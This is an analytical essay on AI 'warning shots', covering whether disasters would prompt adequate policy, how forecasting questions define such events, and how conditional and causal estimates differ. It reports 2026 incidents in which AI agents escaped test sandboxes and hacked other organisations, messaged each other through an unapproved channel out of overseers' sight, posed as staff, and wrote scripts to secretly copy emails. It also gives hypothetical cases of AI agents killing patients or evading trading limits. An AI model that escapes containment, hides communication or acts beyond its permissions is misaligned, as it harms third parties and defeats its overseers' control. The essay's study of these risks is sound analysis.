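Gwern also uses "warning shot" only for events in which nothing bad happened. People would find it much harder to laugh at an AI failure that killed thousands. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that even such a failure might not be a clear enough warning. She imagines an AI that runs hospital equipment, decides that intensive-care patients would be better off dead, and kills several thousand of them by various means. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some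 people are debating end-of-life care instead.

Elmore thinks ChatGPT did work as a warning shot for her. She had already thought about what it would mean if a machine learned to talk without anyone programming the rules of language, so when she saw one do it, she changed her mind about the risk at once and later quit her job. She concludes that the effect of a warning shot is limited by how much people have done beforehand to explain the danger.

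Yudkowsky makes a related argument in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, about signs that AGI is near rather than accidents. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned a little about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for a machine than they had thought. People can similarly explain away an accident by pointing to something peculiar about the case. But investigators can study the logs of a system that killed people, whereas nobody in 1997 could have investigated how far away AGI was.

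### An adequate response may not follow

Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, used COVID-19 to test whether governments respond well to warning shots. In early 2021 he had urged effective altruists to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risks, as a practice run for AI. One target was gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more lethal or more infectious. Soares thought a ban should be far easier to achieve than limits on AI, since only a handful of researchers wanted to do this work, companies had little money at stake, and a pandemic had just killed tens of millions of people. By October 2022, he wrote, the effort had achieved "approximately nothing". Three years later, *If Anyone Builds It* reported that the US government seemed inclined to stop funding the research but that countries had barely coordinated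 on it.

Yudkowsky's essay contains a more general version of this argument, which he calls the law of continued failure. If a country is careless enough to protect all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords, it probably won't fix the problem after thieves steal a hundred million of the passwords, because a country able to respond well to the theft would not have used such passwords.

Soares considered two replies. One is that AI may need only small or imprecise government measures, a view he said he did not really understand. The other is that effective altruists were too new to pandemic policy for their advice to have much influence, but that it would have more in 20 years. He had some sympathy with this but doubted that good advisers make much difference.

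Commenters offered counterexamples. The US government responded forcefully to the September 11 attacks. Governments also prepared for the Y2K computer bug, began tracking asteroids, and helped to secure former Soviet nuclear weapons under the Nunn–Lugar programme, in some cases before any disaster had occurred. Kokotajlo thought that a government could be bad at one problem and good at a harder one, so he saw perhaps a 10% hope of a sane response to AI. Much of the disagreement is about how good the response needs to be. A defender of Soares argued in reply that AGI is harder than anything governments have ever handled, so matching their best past performance would not be enough.

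COVID-19 is also hard to interpret because scientists still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory. The lack of a ban may show that governments respond badly to warnings, or only that they respond badly to disasters whose cause is in dispute. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that even a remote chance of a lab leak should have been enough to justify a ban. That may be right as policy, but it doesn't show what governments would do if the cause were clear. The September 11 attacks are a better guide to that case. The response to them was enormous but partly misdirected, and the site points out that the United States went on to topple the largely unrelated government of Iraq.

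A useful response need not come from governments. One of Elmore's readers argued that accidents are valuable mainly because engineers can study them, as they do after plane crashes. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of Apollo 1, a spacecraft whose crew died in a cabin fire in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the fire's probable cause and redesign the craft. The site argues that AI developers cannot do this, so they retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare.

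Another, more hopeful reason to expect a warning shot to change little is that governments might act without one. *Warning shots: a theory*, an August 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that in other fields politicians could wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives were not at stake. If they realise that AI could kill them too, they may treat it like the threat of war. The post notes that governments seem to have grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. To the extent that governments do the same with AI, their response would reduce the risk about equally with or without a warning shot.

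### Eight criteria for a successful warning shot

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* combines many of these concerns in a list of eight criteria. The event must be likely and happen early enough for people to react. It should also be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, and it must turn them against further AI development (the paper calls this "backlash"). Finally, someone must have a suitable policy ready. The paper leaves this last criterion out of its case studies because it depends little on the type of event. Its assessments of two of the cases are roughly as follows.

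| Criterion | Pandemic caused with AI's help | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible, since AI already helps more people to work on dangerous pathogens | Plausible, though AI also helps defenders |
| Timely | Doubtful, since a severe pandemic could overwhelm governments while AI development continues | Plausible, since similar attacks already happen |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
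| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, since people may get used to worsening attacks |
| Unexpected | Yes | Doubtful, unless the damage or the AI's role is exceptional |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Fairly likely |
| Backlash | Unlikely | Unlikely at first |

People would notice the pandemic, but they might never learn that AI was involved. A pathogen designed with AI may look no different from a natural one. The company behind the AI could search its records, but it might not have kept the relevant conversations or might prefer to hide them. The culprit could also have spread the work over several accounts and models, or used a model that no company monitors.

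AI's role would be easier to spot in an attack on infrastructure. When hackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, for example, the speed of the code changes showed that they were using AI. But such attacks are familiar. A 2015 hack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, did no physical damage, but people remember it better because it led to fuel shortages and panic buying.

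Like a pandemic, an attack on infrastructure could become an argument for more AI. When Anthropic found in 2025 that hackers had used its Claude model to run most of a cyber operation, it argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. If a hostile country had carried out the attack, the public would probably be angrier with that country than with AI developers.

The backlash criterion depends on what one thinks would reduce the risk. The paper favours a halt to developing more general AI, so it counts a surge of spending on defences as a failure. A forecaster who thinks better monitoring and security would substantially reduce the chance of extinction could count the same surge as a partial success.

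Some of the criteria also conflict. Advocates who want support for a policy have to warn people before the event, but people who have heard the warnings will be less surprised by it. Elmore's experience with ChatGPT suggests this conflict can be avoided, since the event itself can surprise people who already know what it would mean.

### A forecast in four steps

In a comment under Soares's essay, one forecaster estimated how likely warning shots are to turn a future that would otherwise end in "doom" into a flourishing one. The forecaster multiplied four probabilities:

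- at least one warning shot happens: 75%
- the alignment and effective altruism communities have a good plan for responding to it: 50%
- they have enough influence to get the plan carried out: 35%
- the plan tips the outcome: 5%

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0066

The result is 0.66%, or about 7 in every 1,000 futures that would otherwise end in doom. The commenter called the numbers very rough, and thought 0.66% was fairly high for something that might make a difference to AI risk.

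Multiplying the factors is valid if they are independent or if each is conditional on the earlier ones coming true. The commenter explained the 5% in this conditional way, but the other figures read like separate estimates, and they are unlikely to be independent. A community with the talent to write a good plan probably also has more influence, but the commenter thought the best plans might be drastic, and drastic plans are harder to get adopted.

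But these dependencies can't make the answer large. A warning shot, a good plan and enough influence can't coincide more often than the least likely of the three, which is enough influence, at 35%. Even if the communities had the other two whenever they had enough influence, the product would be only 0.35 × 0.05, or 1.75%. If the three never coincided, the product would be zero.

The 5% matters more. If it were 20%, the product would be 2.6% with the other factors unchanged. The forecast also leaves out responses that governments or AI companies might devise themselves, and responses that do harm. The MIRI staff member quoted above did consider harm, in a scenario where AGI arrives in 2050 with a 1% chance of things going well. They thought a warning shot in 2023 would be 85% likely to have no major effect, 12% likely to make the situation a lot worse and 3% likely to make it a lot better.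 If "a lot worse" means halving the 1% and "a lot better" means tripling it, the average chance of success is still 1%.

### Does a weak response leave the estimate unchanged?

If these arguments are right, a warning shot would do little to reduce the risk. A forecaster might still need to change their estimate, because the warning shot would be evidence about how dangerous AI is.

In the earlier example, the forecaster thought a warning shot twice as likely if alignment is hard, and the estimate of extinction rose from 21% to 29% assuming no response. In the four-step forecast, a warning shot that has happened has a 0.9% chance (0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05) of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise occur. Reducing the forecaster's risk by that proportion would lower it from 29.1% to 28.8%, so the warning shot would still raise the estimate by about 8 percentage points.

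A warning shot would leave the estimate unchanged only if the response to it cut the risk by about 46%, to the 16% in futures without a warning shot. A 28% cut would bring the risk back to 21%, but a forecaster who expected a response that strong would have started at about 18%, not 21%. Anyone who agrees with Soares about governments should think a 46% cut very unlikely and, unless they have another reason to expect no change, should raise their estimate after a warning shot.

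One such reason is that the failure reveals almost nothing. Without any response, a failure like the hospital agent's deletion of patient records would raise the forecaster's estimate only from 21% to about 22%.

Another reason a forecaster might change their estimate little is that they are already close to certain. Someone who puts 99% on catastrophe, and thinks a warning shot is twice as likely in futures that end in catastrophe as in those that don't, would raise their estimate only to 99.5% after seeing one. This may explain why some very pessimistic people expect to change their estimates so little, whatever they think of governments. A sceptic who starts at 1% and uses the same likelihood ratio would move by only about one percentage point, but that would roughly double their estimate.

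## Which events count as a warning shot

Two forecasters who disagree about the risk after a warning shot may have different events in mind. One may picture an AI agent that escapes from a test and harms nobody, while the other pictures a disaster that kills a million people. Before comparing probabilities, they have to agree on the type of event, how severe it must be, how to decide whether AI caused it, when the forecast period ends and who will judge.

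Two forecasters who define a warning shot as "AI causes a major accident by 2030" could still disagree about whether one has occurred. If an AI system that runs a power grid fails during a heatwave and 40 people die, they could dispute whether 40 deaths make the accident major, and whether the AI or the heat was to blame. They would also need a judge whose verdict both would accept.

### Seven wordings

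The appendices of two Forecasting Research Institute studies show how researchers have tried to fill these gaps. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin and colleagues asked experts to name events that they gave at least a 10% chance of happening and that would change their estimate of extinction risk. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Each question has a code, such as CX30, whose number is usually the year by which the event has to happen. The table compares five of these questions with two from the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues.

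| Question | What has to happen | AI's role | Deadline | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment (CX30) | In one country, any of: 1% of people, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP, frozen out for a year; 5% of voting-age citizens kept out of a national election; travel limits on over 3% of residents for three months; internet limits on over 10% of people for three months; over 5% of citizens barred from certain homes or jobs for a year | AI systems are responsible | 2030 | None named |
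| Deceptive behaviour (ZD30) | Any of: an inquiry finds that an AI system may have deceived its developers or deployers; a system that hid its plan does $10,000 of damage; a top AI company reports deceptive behaviour by its own system | The system comes from a top AI company, and in the first two cases its designers did not intend the action | 2030 | The inquiry, an expert panel or the company |
| Power-seeking shutdown (ZA50) | Developers try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it shows power-seeking behaviour | The system acts autonomously | 2050 | None named |
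| Deaths with an ineffectual response (CX50) | Over 1 million deaths within a year, after which the global response cuts the chance of a repeat by less than 10% | No human in control intended the deaths | 2050 | Expert panels |
| Repeated harms (HS40) | A company worth or earning at least $1 billion causes $10 billion of damage or 1,000 deaths, and a similar event follows within five years | The harm would not have happened without the company's AI | 2045 for the first event, 2050 for both | Expert panel |
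| Warning shot (2023) | Over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | An AI system is the cause | 2030 | None named |
| Escalating warning shots (2023) | 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, then 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three years | In the longer version, the events would not have reached the thresholds without AI developments after 2022 | 2030 | In the longer version, over 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers |

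The researchers called five of these seven events warning shots, but the events have little in common. The damage threshold for ZD30 is $10,000, which is less than a non-fatal workplace injury costs a British employer on average. The threshold for the 2023 "warning shot" is a million times as high. A company could also satisfy ZD30 by reporting that its model had lied in a test, even if the lie caused no damage.

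The $5 million threshold in ZA50 refers to the cost of developing the system, not the harm it causes. This threshold is low. McCaslin and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, a system that plays the board game Go, cost an estimated $35 million to train in 2017. The 2023 study used almost the same question with a $10 million threshold, which also excludes very few systems that a leading company would build.

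CX30 is much more demanding. The US No Fly List had 81,000 people on it in 2016, whereas 3% of US residents is about 10 million. The 5% threshold for voting is about twice the share of voting-age Americans who cannot vote because of a criminal conviction.

The questions often differ substantially from what the experts asked for. The expert behind ZD30 described a system that does something bad or deceptive after its release, and an investigation that rules out a mistake, but the final wording covers systems that are still in testing. Another expert described a major AI disaster that leads the United States, China and other countries to coordinate closely on alignment. The resulting question, MD40, requires an international AI standards organisation with both countries as members, a budget of at least $20 million and leaders who understand extinction risk. A treaty could satisfy it without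 any disaster.

### When the response is part of the definition

CX50 has the opposite problem. A disaster counts only if the world responds badly to it, so the question cannot show how a forecaster expects a disaster to affect the risk.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI accident will kill more than a million people by 2050, and that a good response and an ineffectual one are equally likely. They estimate the chance of extinction at 60% after an ineffectual response, 20% after a good one and 15% if there is no such accident. Their answer to CX50 is 60%. But if they learned only that the accident had happened, their estimate should be 40%, the average of 60% and 20%. Their estimate if CX50 does not happen, about 15%, is also hard to interpret, because it covers both futures without an accident and futures in which people responded well to one.

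A definition can also favor events that lead to good responses, as the EA Forum's does. The same forecaster could reasonably raise their estimate of catastrophe after a warning shot in the CX50 sense and lower it after an event that counts as a warning shot only if more than half of policymakers then want to stop AI development.

The "less than 10%" in CX50 is also ambiguous. It could mean a tenth of the original risk or ten percentage points. If the chance of another such disaster within three years were 8%, even a perfect response could reduce it by only eight points, so on the second reading the panel would have to call that response ineffectual.

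HS40 handles the response more carefully. The expert wanted a condition about companies that cause damage on the scale of a major oil spill and do not respond to feedback. The researchers required a second event of the same general type within five years, instead of asking a panel to rate the companies' response. Outsiders can check this more easily, but a second event is less likely if people respond well to the first, so the response still affects whether the condition is met. The escalating question has the same weakness. To estimate how a single accident would change the risk, a forecaster needs a condition that is met as soon as the accident happens.

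### One wording, several events

The five ways to satisfy CX30 range from an AI system that wrongly throws out millions of votes to a government that uses AI to block websites. The wording does not require the AI to do anything its operators did not want. For example, a government could satisfy CX30 by deliberately using AI to restrict the internet access of more than 10% of its population for three months, provided the blocked sites had been legal.

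Two forecasters could agree on the risk of extinction after each of these events and still give very different answers. Suppose both put it at 5% after deliberate censorship and at 50% after an AI system locks people out against its operators' wishes. The first thinks 90% of the cases that satisfy CX30 would be censorship, so their answer is 9.5%. The second thinks only half would be, which gives 27.5%. The gap comes entirely from their disagreement about how often censorship would be the qualifying event, but a reader could mistake it for a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

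A definition of a warning shot can include the catastrophe it is supposed to precede. The 2023 definition sets a minimum number of deaths but no maximum, so an AI system that killed everyone in 2029 would satisfy it. If a forecaster gives a 4% chance to an event that satisfies the definition by 2030, and a 1% chance to extinction by then, extinction makes up a quarter of the qualifying cases. Their estimate of catastrophe conditional on a warning shot must then be at least 25%, even before they consider what a survivable disaster would reveal.

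The escalating question has this problem too, and it doesn't require the disasters to escalate or to kill anyone. The first could cause $50 billion in damage and the second $10 billion. It is also unclear whether the three-day limit applies to deaths as well as damage, which would matter for a pandemic that killed people slowly.

### Accidents and deliberate harm

Several of the wordings cover both misuse and harm by AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, although misuse is usually weak evidence about alignment. While participants were working on the longer version of the escalating question, Rosenberg and colleagues clarified that it included harm by an AI acting autonomously and a terrorist attack with a biological weapon that advanced AI had made far more dangerous. Drone attacks in Ukraine would not count, because similar violence could have happened without the technology.

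This is a reasonable test of whether AI made a difference, but it does not distinguish a system that acted against its users from one that did what a terrorist asked.

CX50 excludes deaths that someone in control of the AI intended. PV50, another question from McCaslin and colleagues, excludes an incident only if investigators can attribute it entirely to human error or malice. This rule seems more realistic, since most accidents involve some human error, but it also includes cases where the AI played only a small part.

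HS40's test is whether the harm would have happened without AI. This test will become less useful as companies use AI for more of their work. By 2045 a large firm might use AI to plan every delivery and inspect every machine, and almost any disaster the firm caused could then pass the test. A stricter test would be whether the harm would have happened if the AI had followed its instructions.

### The incidents of 2026

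In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. According to its technical report, the company ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. From 8 July, AI agents running on the models got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold material that would help with the tests. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some of Hugging Face's internal credentials.

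OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot for us and the world". The company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. It said that nobody had intended the agents' actions and that its own customers' data was unaffected. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

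Anthropic then found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at a security company, compares these with OpenAI's incidents. In some cases the models broke through their isolation, while in others someone had mistakenly left a route to the internet open while telling the models they were in a simulation.

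In October the research company Trajectory Labs told about 40 AI agents to obtain the official answers to problems that did not exist, supposedly from a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of the incident, reports that the company repeatedly told the agents never to give up but did not tell them to hack anything. The agents looked for weaknesses in Epoch AI's live website, tried to get into private records and posed as members of staff. Trajectory Labs said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this independently.

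Later that month, someone downloaded customer records in bulk from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a software company. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) reports that a security researcher came forward and said an AI agent had escaped from a test. The agent used ARTEX, a security-testing framework that criminals had also used in deliberate attacks.

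On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a less dramatic case, in which one of its agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI thought the behaviour might have come from training the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in its input, but was unsure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

### How the wordings apply

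None of these incidents came close to causing a million deaths or $10 billion of damage, and none shut a large part of a country's population out of its money or its elections. They therefore do not qualify under CX30, CX50, HS40 or either 2023 question. The Hugging Face breach, which the developer itself called a warning shot, would not count as one under five of the seven wordings. The other two, ZA50 and ZD30, are in dispute.

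The Hugging Face breach meets many of ZA50's criteria. ZA50 lists hacking and getting around developers' attempts to limit a system as power-seeking behaviours. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported that the research model was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it almost certainly cost more than $5 million. But ZA50 also requires OpenAI to have tried to disable or destroy the system. Cutting off agents' internet access may not qualify, since the company could run the same model again elsewhere.

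ZA50 also has a loophole. Developers must try to disable the system after it shows power-seeking behaviour, but the behaviour does not have to be the reason. If OpenAI switched the research model off a year later because it had a better one, the condition would arguably be met. AI companies replace their models regularly, so the condition could be much easier to meet than the expert intended.

ZD30 depends on what counts as deception. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages through a software service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose, and the managers responsible for security did not understand this when they investigated an outage in early July. ZD30 allows for passive concealment, so a strict investigator might call the agents' conduct deception, while another might say that using an unapproved channel is not the same as hiding it.

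People also disagree about what type of event the breach was. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses it under headings such as "An ecosystem of misalignment". Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* puts more weight on the test's weak safeguards and does not treat the breach as a sign that rogue agents are about to take over. The two accounts can both be true, because weak safeguards explain how the agents got out but not why they attacked another company. If a condition required "a misalignment failure" without defining the term, the judge would have to settle this disagreement.

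Anthropic's three incidents probably don't meet ZA50 or ZD30, since TechRadar's account describes no deception and no attempt to disable the models. If a model believed it was attacking a practice target, its hacking was arguably not autonomous either.

The Trajectory Labs agents posed as staff at the organisation they were attacking. This does not seem to meet ZD30's deception condition, which requires an inquiry to find that they deceived their developers or deployers. The other ways to meet ZD30 require $10,000 of damage or a report from the company that made the model. Trajectory Labs did not create the model, so ZA50 also fails unless Google tried to disable the model.

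Whether an event counts as a warning shot can depend on attribution, as the WorkOS case shows. The company disclosed the breach on 2 November and blamed an AI agent four days later, after the researcher had come forward. If the researcher hadn't, the breach might have looked like an ordinary theft. ZD30 would apply only if ARTEX was running a model from one of the top three AI companies and there was evidence of deception. ZA50 would again require the model's developer to try to disable it.

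OpenAI's email case may come closest to meeting ZD30, although it did no harm. OpenAI, a leading company, reported that its agent had written scripts to do something secretly, which is arguably equivalent to deceptive behaviour. A strict judge could object that the agent never ran the scripts. A company can also prevent the condition from being met in this way by not reporting such a case, which creates an awkward incentive. If ZD30 does not happen, a forecaster would not know whether the systems had behaved honestly or the companies had kept quiet.

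The date of a warning shot can be disputed too. Some of OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to the internet by 26 May, and one of the company's teams had noticed. The attack on Hugging Face came in July, and the full report was published in August. If a forecasting question had closed at the end of June, its answer could depend on whether the warning shot was the first escape, the attack or the disclosure.

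### A condition that people could judge

A forecaster interested in accidents caused by misaligned AI could use a condition like this one:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, an AI system gets around a restriction set by its developer or user. Within 30 days, its actions kill at least 10 people or do at least $100 million of economic damage to people or organisations other than its developer. No one directed it to cause such harm, and the event kills no more than 10 million people in the following year. The event counts as having happened only if at least four members of a five-person panel agree, by the end of 2032, that it met all these conditions.

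The requirement that the system bypass a restriction is a proxy for misalignment. It is easier to check than the system's goals, though it will miss some cases. An agent that a hospital has given the wrong permissions would not count, because it did not bypass any restriction. A model that attacks a real company through a connection its testers left open would not count either, if they told it that the attack was a simulation. A terrorist's use of AI to make a weapon does not meet the requirement because a person directed the harm.

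Suppose instead that a bank tells an AI agent to stay within a trading limit, and the agent opens accounts elsewhere to get around it. If customers and other banks lose $150 million within a month, that meets the condition, whether or not any government responds. The condition should exclude falls in share prices, as Rosenberg and colleagues did when they clarified their definition of damage, because a frightening announcement can cut a company's market value by billions without destroying anything.

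The maximum of 10 million deaths excludes extinction from the condition. The panel has two years after the deadline to decide because investigators may take a long time to identify AI's role, but the system must get around the restriction by the end of 2030. For a question about regulation, Rosenberg and colleagues planned a panel with equal numbers of members recommended by worried and sceptical participants. The same method could supply four of this panel's five members, and those four could then choose the fifth. They should do this before anyone makes a forecast.

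The thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million are judgement calls. Lower ones would make the condition more likely to be met but would include incidents that few people outside the industry would notice. With much higher ones, forecasters would be guessing about something most of them thought would never happen. Someone who thinks harmless escapes are just as revealing could write a second condition without the damage threshold. The Hugging Face breach would probably have met that second condition if the period had begun a year earlier.

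## Separating what a warning shot shows from what it causes

Forecasters who agree on exactly what counts as a warning shot can still answer different questions about it. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledged that participants could interpret the conditional questions in the 2023 study in two ways. An "all-else-equal" forecast includes only the event's own effect on the risk. An "all-things-considered" forecast also includes what the event would reveal about the world in 2030.

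Based on the participants' comments, the researchers believed that most had given the all-things-considered forecast. For example, one concerned participant said that a year of more than 15% economic growth would mean people had built AGI, and almost certainly superintelligence, and had survived the year, so they would lower their estimate to perhaps 25%. Economic growth doesn't protect anyone from AI, so it would lower the estimate only because of what it implied.

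Rosenberg and colleagues said that they could not conclude much about whether participants thought an event would be good or bad in itself. They give the example of AI regulations that reduce the risk but that a government passes only because AI has become alarming. A forecaster could become more worried after hearing about the regulations without thinking that they do any harm. The reduction in risk and the bad news could also cancel out. The concerned group's median estimate was 21% whether or not the US government required developers to test AI systems before deployment. Its members may have thought that the tests would achieve nothing, or that the tests would help but would be required only after bad news.

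### Conditional and interventional estimates

Alignment difficulty is a confounder because it affects the chance of both a warning shot and a catastrophe. Takeoff speed and developers' carelessness may also be confounders. The warning shot itself affects the risk mainly through how people respond to it.

A warning shot by definition comes before the catastrophe, which rules out reverse causation but not confounding. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives the example of vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer and thinner, and they smoke less. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little. The difference in death rates is useful to an insurer who has just seen someone's blood test, but someone deciding whether to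 take a supplement needs the trial results.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(U|do(W)) to distinguish an interventional estimate from a conditional one, P(U|W). If alignment difficulty is the only confounder, the two are:

P(U|W) = P(hard|W) × P(U|hard, W) + P(easy|W) × P(U|easy, W)

P(U|do(W)) = P(hard) × P(U|hard, W) + P(easy) × P(U|easy, W)

The conditional and interventional estimates differ only in their weights. The conditional estimate takes its weights from the forecaster's view of alignment difficulty after the warning shot, and the interventional estimate takes them from the forecaster's view before it.

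To make the interventional estimate, the forecaster has to suppose that they learn nothing about alignment from the failure, but that everyone else responds as if it were real. The public would probably respond quite differently if they knew it was staged.

### A worked model

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard. As in the earlier example, the chance of a warning shot is 60% if alignment is hard and 30% if it is easy. Without a warning shot, the chance of extinction is 50% if alignment is hard and 5% if it is easy. The response to a warning shot multiplies these risks by 0.7, reducing them to 35% and 3.5%.

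Out of 1,000 possible futures, 390 have a warning shot. Alignment is hard in 180 of these, and 63 of those 180 end in extinction. Alignment is easy in the other 210, and about 7 of those end in extinction. In total, about 70 of the 390 futures with a warning shot end in extinction, or 18.0%. Of the 610 futures without a warning shot, alignment is hard in 120 and easy in 490, and about 84 or 85 of the 610 end in extinction, or 13.9%. The overall risk of extinction is 15.5%.

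For the interventional estimates, the forecaster goes back to a 30% chance that alignment is hard. If someone caused a warning shot in every future, the risk would be 0.3 × 35% + 0.7 × 3.5%, or 13.0%. If someone prevented one in every future, it would be 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5%, or 18.5%.

| | Warning shot | No warning shot |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: people learn whether it happened | 18.0% | 13.9% |
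| Interventional: someone causes or prevents it | 13.0% | 18.5% |

The warning shot causes the risk to fall by 5.6 percentage points, from 18.5% to 13.0%, yet the forecaster should be more worried after seeing one.

With no response, the risk in futures with a warning shot would be 25.8%. The break-even multiplier is therefore 13.9 / 25.8, or about 0.54, the same 46% cut as in the earlier example. If the multiplier is between 0.54 and 1, a warning shot reduces the risk but raises the estimate. In the earlier case of a system that hides its actions from its developers, the break-even multiplier would be about 0.42.

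The model assumes that the response works equally well whether alignment is hard or easy, which may be too optimistic. If the response instead multiplied the risk by 0.8 when alignment is hard and by 0.5 when it is easy, the estimate after a warning shot would be 19.8% rather than 18.0%. The estimate depends mainly on how well the response works when alignment is hard, because most of the risk comes from that case.

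People who use the wrong row of the table could make bad decisions. A government that saw only the 18.0% and 13.9% figures might try to prevent warning shots. If it hid failures or patched the visible ones without making alignment any easier, the risk in the model would rise from 15.5% to 18.5%. Someone who hears that warning shots reduce risk could make the opposite mistake and feel reassured when one happens. The interventional figures also don't justify staging a warning shot, because they leave out the harm it would do and assume that nobody would find out.

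### The same answers from opposite views

Suppose a second forecaster also gives a 39% chance of a warning shot, an 18.0% chance of extinction if one happens, and a 13.9% chance if not. This forecaster thinks warning shots are equally likely whether alignment is hard or easy, so one would not be evidence about how hard alignment is. They expect governments to respond to a warning shot by racing to build more powerful systems, which would increase the risk from 13.9% to 18.0%.

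The two forecasters agree on every probability in the 2023 format, including the overall risk of 15.5%. But one thinks a warning shot cuts the risk by 30%, and the other thinks it increases the risk by 30%. More careful versions of the same questions would not reveal this disagreement, so someone has to ask the forecasters why they would change their estimates.

The problem is worse if forecasters interpret the prompt differently. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability of catastrophe if an event happened, and used each participant's other answers to calculate the probability if it did not. Suppose the first forecaster took the prompt in the all-else-equal sense and answered 13.0%. The calculation would then give 17.1% for no warning shot, which is neither their conditional estimate (13.9%) nor their interventional one (18.5%). Anyone comparing 13.0% with 17.1% would conclude that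 a warning shot would make this forecaster less worried, when it would make them more worried.

### Asking about each step

One way to separate the two effects is to ask about each step. An interviewer could ask how likely alignment is to be hard, both now and after a warning shot, how likely a strong response would be, and how likely extinction is for each combination of difficulty and response. The first forecaster might say:

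- alignment is hard: 30% now, 46% after a warning shot
- a strong response follows a warning shot: 60%
- extinction if alignment is hard: 25% with a strong response, 50% without
- extinction if alignment is easy: 2.5% with a strong response, 5% without

A strong response has a 60% chance and halves the risk, so the average multiplier is 0.7, as before. Combining the answers with the 46% gives the conditional estimate of 18.0%, and replacing the 46% with 30% gives the interventional estimate of 13.0%. The second forecaster's answers to the same questions would make the source of the disagreement obvious, because their probability that alignment is hard would not change after a warning shot.

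This method assumes that "hard" and "easy" capture everything that makes both warning shots and catastrophe more likely. If careless developers also make both more likely, the supposedly causal figure will still partly reflect what a warning shot reveals about carelessness. The interviewer could add a question about carelessness, but each added question multiplies the number of combinations to estimate. Alignment difficulty has no agreed measure, so two people who both answer 46% may mean different things.

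Forecasters can also easily control for the wrong things. Dynomight explains in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that one needs to control for everything that influences both the event and the outcome, but for nothing that the event influences. Here that means controlling for alignment difficulty but not for the response to the warning shot. In this model, a warning shot affects the outcome only through the response, so if an interviewer compared futures with and without a warning shot but with equally strong responses, the warning shot would appear to have no effect. The forecaster has to average over the possible responses instead.

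Even the figures for strong and weak responses may be confounded. Governments that respond well to a warning shot may also be better at regulating AI in general, so the response itself may not account for the whole gap between 25% and 50%. An interviewer could ask what would happen if the same government responded more strongly or more weakly, though people may find it hard to imagine a competent government responding badly.

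### Asking about luck

Another approach is to imagine a case where chance decides whether a warning shot occurs. Suppose a bank audits a random half of its AI agent's transactions, and the agent tries to move money without permission. If the audit covers that transaction, the bank quietly blocks it; otherwise, the agent causes a banking crisis that everyone hears about. A forecaster who knows about the attempt learns the same thing about the agent either way, so any difference between their estimates of catastrophe in the two cases should come from what other people do.

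In the model, the estimates would be 18.0% after the crisis and 25.8% after the blocked attempt, if the bank did nothing more about it. The difference is 7.7 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for the interventional estimates, because agents make such attempts more often in dangerous worlds, where a 30% cut removes more percentage points. It is therefore better to ask what proportion of the risk the response would remove than how many percentage points.

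This assumes that people respond to an unlucky failure as they would to any other, which may not be true. If the public learned that an audit would have prevented the crisis half the time, they might blame the audit rather than the AI. Dynomight raises a similar problem with economist Robin Hanson's idea of studying the effects of election results by betting only on very close elections, where the winner is almost random. The closeness of the result might itself cause riots.

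Luck can also affect when a failure happens. The same flawed agent might fail this year or next, depending on when a customer first gives it a particular task. But comparing those two cases shows only how much an extra year of warning helps. If people would respond equally well to a failure next year, the extra year could help very little, even if having no warning at all would be disastrous.

### Asking before and after the response

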